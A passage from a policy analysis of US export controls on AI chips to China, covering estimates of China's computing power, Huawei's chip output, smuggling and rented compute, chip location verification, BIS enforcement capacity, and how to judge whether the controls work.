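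Dependence on rented chips also varies by company, which a national average would hide. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on rented chips more heavily.

### Chips made in China

The best-known official figure is from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. On 12 June 2025 he told a congressional hearing that Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of them would go to customers in China (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei could make "just 200,000", which turns an upper limit into a point estimate. Kessler gave no margin of error or method, but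 he warned Congress against "a false sense of security" because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered a higher figure for Huawei's 2025 output, 800,000 chips, which it described as double the highest public estimate. Even then, Huawei would have produced only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* shows why the estimates differ so much. The Chinese chip maker SMIC produces the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and each Huawei 910C chip contains two. Output depends on how much of SMIC's advanced capacity goes to Huawei and on the yield, the share of dies that work. Outsiders know neither figure well, and SMIC has no reason to publish them. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it made nothing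 else, or several million if Huawei got a smaller share of its capacity and yields improved a little.

A working die is also useless without high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of this memory now limits Huawei more than anything else, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. CXMT, the Chinese company that is supposed to fill the gap, has started making a version that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. An analyst who counts only dies could easily overestimate Huawei's output of computing power by several times.

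An overestimate of Chinese chip production may have influenced US export policy. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and Bloomberg reported that officials had relied on an estimate that Huawei's production of the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Representative John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask for the analysis behind the estimate. He argued that Huawei's flagship chip had not really been made in China. The research firm TechInsights had found that its main components came from TSMC in Taiwan and two South Korean companies, and TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. With that supply cut off, Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C in quantity.

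Within six months, one part of the administration had put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 chips or fewer, and another expected at least ten times as many the following year. Some of the difference could come from growth in production, or from Huawei assembling chips from a stockpile of Taiwanese dies, which an estimate of SMIC's capacity would not include. But outside estimates for 2026 are much closer to Kessler's. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. At two and a half H100s to a B300, this is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 2.3 million for three million 910Cs.

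Both sides were defending a policy on selling the H200 to China. Refusing to sell it achieves little if Huawei can make millions of good chips, but if Huawei can't, selling it gives China something it lacks. This is a reason to publish the calculation, since the two sides disagree about yields and memory supply and can't both be right.

### Measuring Huawei's data center at Horinger

Analysts can also check production figures by looking for the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) does this for a Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

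Epoch's estimate starts with satellite images. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the number and size of a building's cooling units indicate how much power the equipment inside can draw. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, reports that four buildings at Horinger have the dense cooling that AI chips need, with a capacity of 286 megawatts. Epoch compared this with the capacity of the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts). The three figures are close enough to rule out a large error.

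Epoch also uses the images to estimate when buildings were operating. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored smears, which Epoch takes as a sign that a building is running. Water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside are further hints. These signs suggest that the first building was operating in June 2025, another in May 2026 and a third in August.

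Local records supply some details that overhead images don't show. Officials announced that a fourth building had passed its completion filing around 23 September 2026, and Epoch allowed three more months for installing servers. Epoch also assumed that the server racks in Horinger's halls were about 76 percent occupied, the reported rate for the area. At full occupancy, its estimate would be about a third higher.

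The last step, from power to chips, needs the most guesswork because photographs don't show which chips are inside a building. Epoch used estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay before buyers install the chips, to arrive at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they equal 81,000 H100s and draw 170 megawatts. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power, so the same halls filled with those would hold roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. This uncertainty is small at a site whose owner makes its own chips, but at a site with an unknown tenant it could more than double the estimate. Procurement records are valuable because a tender can name the chip.

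Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. It has more than half as many 910Cs as Kessler's upper limit for Huawei's total output in 2025. The chip count and Kessler's limit can both be right, because most of the site opened in 2026. Epoch derived the chip count partly from estimates of Huawei's sales, so it is not a fully independent check on Huawei's output.

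### Adding up the parts

| Part | Period | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Largest source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases, H20 only | 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | Leaves out older chips and the H200 |
| Smuggled | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Share of smuggling that anyone detects |
| Rented abroad | Late 2026 | 1 to 1.2 million | Who the tenants are |
| Huawei's output, Kessler | 2025 | At most about 150,000 | No published method |
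| Huawei's output, outside estimate | 2026 | 155,000 to 400,000 | Yield and memory supply |

The rows cover different periods and leave out China's other chip makers, so they do not add up to a total. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria made a fuller count of this kind and arrived at about 2.7 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by a ChinaTalk colleague, instead estimated how much computing China's chatbots, surveillance systems, model training and other uses require, and arrived at 2.8 million. Zakaria and the colleague had not shared their numbers beforehand.

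The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 2.8 million figure depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The work itself needed about 558,000 H100-equivalents. The 2.8 million total assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are operating at any moment, within a plausible range of 10 to 30 percent. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

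By October, the Institute for Progress put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, ServerNews reported. ChinaTalk did not state a new total in November, but if the 1.2 million H100-equivalents it counted as rented are a fifth of China's supply, the total is about 6 million. China added many chips in 2026, but some of the increase comes from a change of method, because ChinaTalk also replaced its model and cut the rented share from more than a third to a fifth.

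The institute's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. It attributed nearly a quarter of China's supply to renting and another fifth to smuggling, which leaves about 2.7 million for legal imports and Chinese-made chips. Epoch estimated that those two sources totaled about 1.2 million at the end of 2025, and the institute itself estimated that Huawei would add at most 400,000 in 2026. Other Chinese chip makers might explain part of the difference.

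China also publishes its own total. An official at an industry research center said the country's AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to a Bulgarian report, *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 Chasa, 2026). The figure for June 2025 was 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). If the new figure also uses 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. This is close to the amount of legal and domestic computing power implied by the institute's shares, but nobody outside China knows whether the official count includes smuggled chips.

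Forecasts have been less accurate than counts. In 2025 the market research firm IDC expected China to have 2,782 exaflops in 2028. A year later it expected China to have nearly that much, 2,576.5 exaflops, in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

### What officials have said about DeepSeek's chips

Officials have said more about DeepSeek than about any other company. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded.

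Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek did not answer. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed.

Nvidia was in a good position to know about DeepSeek's H800s. Its staff had given DeepSeek technical help in 2024, according to company documents described in a letter by Moolenaar (The Standard, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Nvidia would have known much less about any H100s that DeepSeek bought from a smuggler.

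In February 2026 a senior administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia, and would remove signs of their use. According to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official declined to explain how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The official expected the model within about a week, but V4 came out two months later.

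Outsiders could do little to check this claim until November, when Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue searched for the starting values and chip layouts that best reproduced those traces. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

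DeepSeek's V3 matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H800, and both versions of V4 matched Blackwell. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs, it missed this one. Kimi K3 also matched a group of Blackwell chips that includes the GB300, which is consistent with the White House's accusation against Moonshot.

DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, though the number could be as low as 750 or as high as 6,000. The estimate assumes that DeepSeek kept training the model on the kind of chip it started on, which the fingerprint makes likely but does not prove.

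The study therefore supports the official's main claim about Blackwell but not the rest of the official's account. The chips leave the same fingerprint in Inner Mongolia as in a rented data center in Malaysia, where renting them could have been legal in early 2026. The method also does not settle the 2025 argument over H800s and H100s, because the two chips leave identical traces.

Satellites would not help much either. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so 2,500 chips need less than 5 megawatts, around 3 percent of what Horinger uses. If the February claim about the location is right, officials more likely learned the location from a person, an intercepted message or a supplier's records than from a satellite image.

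## Following chips and rented computing after sale

To enforce the controls, officials have to follow individual chips after they are sold and find out who rents them. Most of their tools depend on what companies tell them, so they work badly when a company lies.

### Licenses and exporters' records

BIS learns most about a sale when the exporter needs a license, because the exporter has to name the buyer and the intended use before shipping. A license can also come with conditions. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), an exporter selling Nvidia's H200 to China has to show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. After delivery, BIS largely has to trust the buyer to do the screening.

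In May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Smugglers evade this requirement by hiding the Chinese owner. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote one of the smuggling estimates in the previous section, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China, after which the shell company disappears.

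The remote-access rule of November 2026 makes this harder, because most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries now need a license. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity, the computing power and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The first reports would have been due on 1 December. They should give BIS a running count of the chips that American companies receive in those countries, but they should not be expected to show what happens to the chips afterwards.

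### End-use checks

BIS can visit a foreign buyer before it grants a license or after the goods arrive. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists 1,509 such checks in 2023, up from 1,033 ten years earlier. The checks covered everything BIS controls, including firearms and aerospace parts. BIS processed 37,943 license applications that year, about 25 for every check.

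BIS has also made few checks in some of the places where they would be most useful. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that a lack of money had limited checks in countries known for passing American chips on to Russia.

Inspectors who visit can find that a buyer does not exist or that servers are missing. But the owner can move the servers a week later, and counting them does not reveal who is using them over the internet.

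Nvidia makes its own checks at customers' sites. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed in 2026 by saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. That count does not cover chips that Megaspeed imported but never installed at those sites, which could number about 50,000 by Epoch AI's figures. When Huang made the remark, American and Singaporean investigators had been looking into Megaspeed for more than a year. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

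### The Entity List

BIS has to know about a company before adding it to the Entity List, so the list detects nothing by itself. Listing a company makes later sales to it easier to catch, because exporters check their customers' names against the list. BIS added 465 names in 2023, compared with 185 in 2013.

A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. Less than two months later, BIS (2025) suspended this 50 percent rule for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS prolonged it, and the bureau's news page has no announcement either way. Without the 50 percent rule, an exporter can lawfully treat an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company, unless another rule applies.

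### Tips and criminal cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, and a separate indictment in November 2025 concerned chips allegedly routed through Thailand and Malaysia. Epoch AI counts the servers in the Supermicro case among chips that had gone missing by the end of 2025. If the charges are true, prosecutors acted after very many chips had already been smuggled.

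Export cases can take years to resolve. Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, shipped $126 million worth of machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List in 2021 and 2022, and BIS announced the penalty in February 2026. The German company Bosch sold sensors and software to Huawei without a license from September 2020 to September 2024, and BIS announced that settlement in June 2026. Huawei is probably one of the most closely watched buyers in the world, yet the sales continued for four years, and Bosch reported them itself.

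These delays are a bigger problem for warning than for punishment. DeepSeek went from V2 to V4 in two years, so a four-year case may establish how a developer got the chips for a model that nobody uses any more. In August 2026 two senators proposed extending the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, because smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. The extension would let prosecutors bring older cases but would not help them detect smuggling sooner.

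Tips from insiders might help agencies follow chips after sale. An employee who has seen colleagues relabel servers, for example, knows something that customs records don't show. Under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, informants could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill still needed the House's approval. The reward would appeal mainly to people outside China, since an informant inside the country would run a much greater risk.

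Journalists and private researchers also find cases. Tom's Hardware reported that the nonprofit C4ADS examined trade from 2022 to 2025 and linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. In November 2026 Bloomberg found evidence of restricted Blackwell chips in a Chinese data center, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. BIS may have already known about some of this, but trade records and reporting can evidently reveal large diversions without spying.

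### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would let someone check a chip's location without visiting it. The chip contains a secret key, and the checker has a matching public key. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied. Because the number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

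The server also times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay. If the chip is known to need at least 2 milliseconds to sign the number, at most 8 are left for travel and the limit falls to 800 km. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make light travel faster through the fiber.

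How much this proves depends on the geography. If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor replies to a server in nearby Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, because even the southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A server in Bangkok would have to get the reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule China out, because the Chinese border is only a little over 800 km away. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

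The method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, Transformer reported. But a chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply. A missing reply could result from smuggling, a fault or a badly configured firewall, so it would give officials a lead, not proof. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone extracted it, a computer in Malaysia could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen, making the chip appear to be in Malaysia.

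### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia resisted mandatory tracking. It and other companies in an industry group said chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Nvidia also said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*). The objection to secrecy has little force against signed challenges, which can run with the owner's knowledge. The objection about testing is stronger, because a demonstration with cooperative users does not show how well the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might want to cheat.

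Nvidia has since weakened its own case by promoting something similar to customers. Its Fleet Intelligence software collects data on the condition and use of chips and estimates where they are, partly from network delays. Customers install it themselves and can inspect its code, and Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a chip. When the software first appeared, Jacobs judged in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

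On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). For comparison, Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. The software can check signed proof of identity from Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not from Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or how the audits would check locations.

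The requirement also does not cover customers other than neoclouds, and it does not specify who receives the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia does not automatically get the location of every chip that runs the software. If a neocloud only has to produce the records for an audit, BIS will not see them until it suspects something or conducts an audit.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version did not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let existing business practices count as security measures. It would have required chip companies to report suspected diversion to the Commerce Department.

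A bill in Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, and the president had to sign it.

The word "or" gives the Commerce Department wide discretion. It could require a signed reply from the chip, which would be hard to fake, or only an inventory. That inventory might be a spreadsheet that the owner fills in, which would add little to the records exporters already keep. Either way, a requirement for new exports would not by itself cover chips already in China.

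### Finding out who rents the chips

A company in Beijing can remotely use a chip that stays where its license allows. For years BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export, so the main US export law gave the agency little information about cloud customers.

In January 2024 BIS proposed using two executive orders to collect information on rented computing. American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on an order from the end of Trump's first term, but BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule on either requirement.

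In May 2025 BIS warned exporters that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms was a "red flag", a sign that the chips might support weapons programs or military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)). The warning did not require anyone to report such a red flag.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to regulate remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*), but the Senate still had not passed it as of 17 November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defense bill, would also limit remote access.

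Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule in November 2026 that requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether a Chinese company owns or controls them. If the data center refuses to provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The duty continues after delivery, because a data center that later starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company needs its own license. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, may therefore not have wanted it.

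Companies reacted quickly. Engadget reported that Nvidia blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and ABP Live reported that it would not sell to customers who rent more than half their chips to Chinese companies. This percentage limit does not match the government's limit, though. A data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, even though that is more than five times the BIS threshold of about 750.

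The rule also does not cover computing power below its threshold. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. If it trained one model across all of them, the sites would count as linked because they shared a workload. If it used each site for separate experiments or to answer customers' questions, the sites might not count as linked, and each operator would see only a tenth of the total.

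The rule doesn't require cloud companies to report what Chinese customers do with the computing power they can still legally rent. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). But a company has little reason to report a suspicious customer it profits from. Malaysia may be a better source, since its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

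Mandatory reports of large training runs, like those BIS proposed in 2024, could warn officials months before a release that a Chinese developer was building a large model. Cloud companies often cannot see what a customer is computing, but their bills show how many chips the customer used and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the compute used for training.

The reporting threshold would decide which models officials heard about. Suppose cloud companies had to report runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Pre-training Kimi K3 on 33 trillion tokens would take about twice that, so a company that rented out the chips would have to report it. DeepSeek's V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall well below the threshold, and V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10²⁴, slightly below it. Developers could also split post-training into many smaller jobs to stay under the threshold. No American rule would produce reports on training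 in China's own data centers.

### Whether BIS has the people to do this

The bureau's export control officers, stationed abroad, carry out many of the end-use checks. There were 11 worldwide when the Senate subcommittee reported in December 2024, according to *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia* (Madhani and Boak, 2024). If they had made all 1,509 of the previous year's checks themselves, each would have averaged more than two a week, in several countries and for every kind of product.

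| Date | Annual budget | Export control officers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $191 million | 11 |
| June 2025 | $303 million requested for 2026 | 12, with 30 wanted |
| April 2026 | $235 million approved for 2026 | 25 |
| April 2026 | $450 million requested for 2027 | More than 65 wanted |

The June 2025 staffing figures come from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), the two 2026 budget figures from Torres (2026), and the latest officer numbers from Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The figure of 25 may include posts BIS had not yet filled.

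The Senate staff called BIS's funding mostly stagnant since 2010, while GAO calculated that it grew by 52 percent after inflation between 2013 and 2024. The two assessments start from different years, and much of the growth did not go to export controls. Of the 182 positions BIS gained between 2013 and 2024, 104 went to a new office that protects American communications technology from foreign threats. The branch that handles licenses gained one position, going from 217 to 218, while license applications rose by 53 percent.

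BIS had 585 funded positions in the 2024 fiscal year, 52 of them vacant. Its request for 2027 would bring the total to 1,077, including 290 new enforcement agents, 57 new staff to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 new engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Subtracting those 385 new positions leaves at most about 690 existing ones. In its 2026 budget request, BIS (2025) reported an average of 26 cases and 19 leads per agent.

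GAO criticized BIS for being unable to show how many people it needed. BIS last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016 and stopped citing it in budget requests after 2017. When GAO asked for the calculations behind a newer assessment, BIS did not provide the model it had used. The bureau may well be right that it needs hundreds more people, but Congress has had to trust its figure.

BIS also had trouble sharing what it knew. The Defense, Energy and State departments review license applications, but the information they need is spread over several classified and unclassified systems. For example, BIS stores its reports on how risky foreign buyers are on a classified site that few people in the other departments can open. Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know such a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended refusing a license simply because the resulting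 dispute would make BIS show them more of the file.

Defense officials also said they had found seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions the agencies had agreed on. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said those conditions were redundant or irrelevant. The Defense Department learned of the removals only when it looked up old licenses as precedents. The Commerce Department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which included a long-term staffing plan and better access to files.

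Old software makes these problems worse. The Senate staff found that BIS's core systems dated from 2006 and that it could not afford the technology to analyze all the data it had. The November 2026 rule adds monthly export reports and licenses for data centers to BIS's workload. One of the August 2026 Senate bills would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, for no more than five years each, which might help with the analysis.

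Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is believable, since Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was larger than BIS's budget for the year. But a bureau that has to justify its agents by the fines they bring in has a reason to pursue large companies that can pay rather than, for example, a shell company in Malaysia that has already disappeared.

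## Judging whether the export controls work

No US agency has published an estimate of how far the export controls have set China back, and people who argue about it often have different goals in mind. GAO's December 2024 report, *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, records the official goals. BIS said that China could use advanced chips to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. In September 2022, a month before the first rule, the national security adviser described a broader goal. The United States would try to keep as large a lead as possible in certain key technologies, instead of staying a couple of generations ahead as it had long tried to do. The first rule also restricted chip-making equipment, to keep China from producing advanced chips itself.

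### What each aim would require

Judging whether the controls meet their military aim requires evidence of what China's armed forces and their suppliers use. A commercial model's test scores provide little evidence of this, since many military systems need far fewer chips than a frontier training run. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) mentions a report of hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies sought Nvidia chips despite the controls. These cases show demand, but an evaluator would also need to know how many attempts succeeded and what the buyers did when an attempt failed.

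For frontier AI, the natural measures are the capability lag and the computing power behind the leading models. For chip-making, the measures are how many working chips China produces, how advanced those chips are, and how many of the machines that make them are foreign.

A control can serve one aim and harm another. If Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba, Alibaba's next model may come out later, but Huawei gains a customer whose money helps it build better chips. Whether people think the control works will depend on whether they look at Alibaba's model or Huawei's sales.

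### Why the lag cannot settle it

Officials have sometimes judged the controls by China's position alone, without asking where China would have been without them. In 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro was years behind American ones and concluded that "the export controls are working", according to Quartz's *The gap between AI development in the U.S. and China could 'expand'*. But Chinese chips were also behind before 2022, so the lag alone does not show how much the controls added to it.

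Smuggling, distillation and better training methods all change the same lag, which a simple calculation with assumed numbers can illustrate. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by training efficiency. Suppose that at the frontier it grows twelvefold a year, threefold from more computing power and fourfold from better methods. If the leading American developer has A times the effective compute of its Chinese rival, the rival's lag is:

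lag in months = 12 × log(A) ÷ log(12)

A tenfold compute advantage gives a lag of about 11 months. Suppose distillation helps the Chinese developer as much as doubling its compute would.

| US advantage in training compute | Benefit of distillation to the Chinese developer | Remaining advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | None | 10 times | 11 months |
| 10 times | Same as doubling its compute | 5 times | 8 months |
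| 5 times | None | 5 times | 8 months |

The lag CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro was also eight months. That is equally consistent with strong chip controls that distillation partly offsets and with leaky controls and no distillation. The first would call for better account monitoring, and the second for better chip tracking.

An analyst who knew that the real advantage was fivefold and that distillation played no part would still not know the effect of the controls, because that depends on how much compute the Chinese developer would have had without them. If it would have had twice as much, the controls added a little over three months to the lag. If it could have afforded only 20 percent more, they added less than one month.

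The lag also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, a fivefold advantage would mean a lag of 12 months. If growth sped up to twelvefold a year, the lag would fall to eight months, even though the Chinese developer was still behind its rival by the same factor. Someone watching only the lag might conclude that the controls had begun to fail.

The delay between a rule and its effect also makes the controls harder to judge. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, Hindustan Times reports, so a new restriction may not affect their models for a year or more.

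### Evidence that the controls hold China back

Chinese executives have become unusually frank about shortages of computing power. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company's shortage could worsen over the next two years. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, called the combined effect of the new chip rules and the American campaign against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

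Lau and Wu were speaking to investors, so they had little reason to exaggerate a weakness. But a shortage is a convenient excuse for a disappointing model, and Alibaba designs its own chips and would like others to see them as necessary. The statements concern what the executives expect from the November 2026 rule, so they are weak evidence about the previous four years. Censorship may bias such evidence in the other direction. Chen's essay on Chinese AI's "darkest hour" circulated widely in the industry and then disappeared from the internet.

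Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that the restrictions had barely affected firms that build AI into their products, because few of them train their own models. If Jia is right, the controls may slow the training of frontier models but do little to keep AI out of ordinary businesses, or out of military uses that need only a finished model.

China has caused some of its own chip shortage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records, released that month by a House committee chairman, which show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and China has in effect blocked imports of the H200. If all the approved chips had been H200s and had reached China, they would have increased its computing power by roughly 15 to 20 percent,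 based on the totals of 4.6 to 6 million H100-equivalents for late 2026. Blaming this whole shortfall on American controls would overstate their effect. Castro would answer that the controls convinced Beijing it could not depend on American suppliers.

The same records are also relevant to the controls' military aim. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If those chips had arrived, the Commerce Department would have licensed the kind of sale that BIS cited as a reason for the controls.

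Limits on service after a launch are another possible sign. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an investor newsletter, treats Moonshot's pause on new subscribers after the Kimi K3 launch as an early warning of a chip shortage. But demand for a popular product can exceed its maker's computing capacity in any country, especially at a low price like Moonshot's. The pause would be better evidence if it lasted for months, or if American companies with similar growth did not need one. It is also evidence only about the chips Moonshot uses to serve customers, which may differ from those it uses for training.

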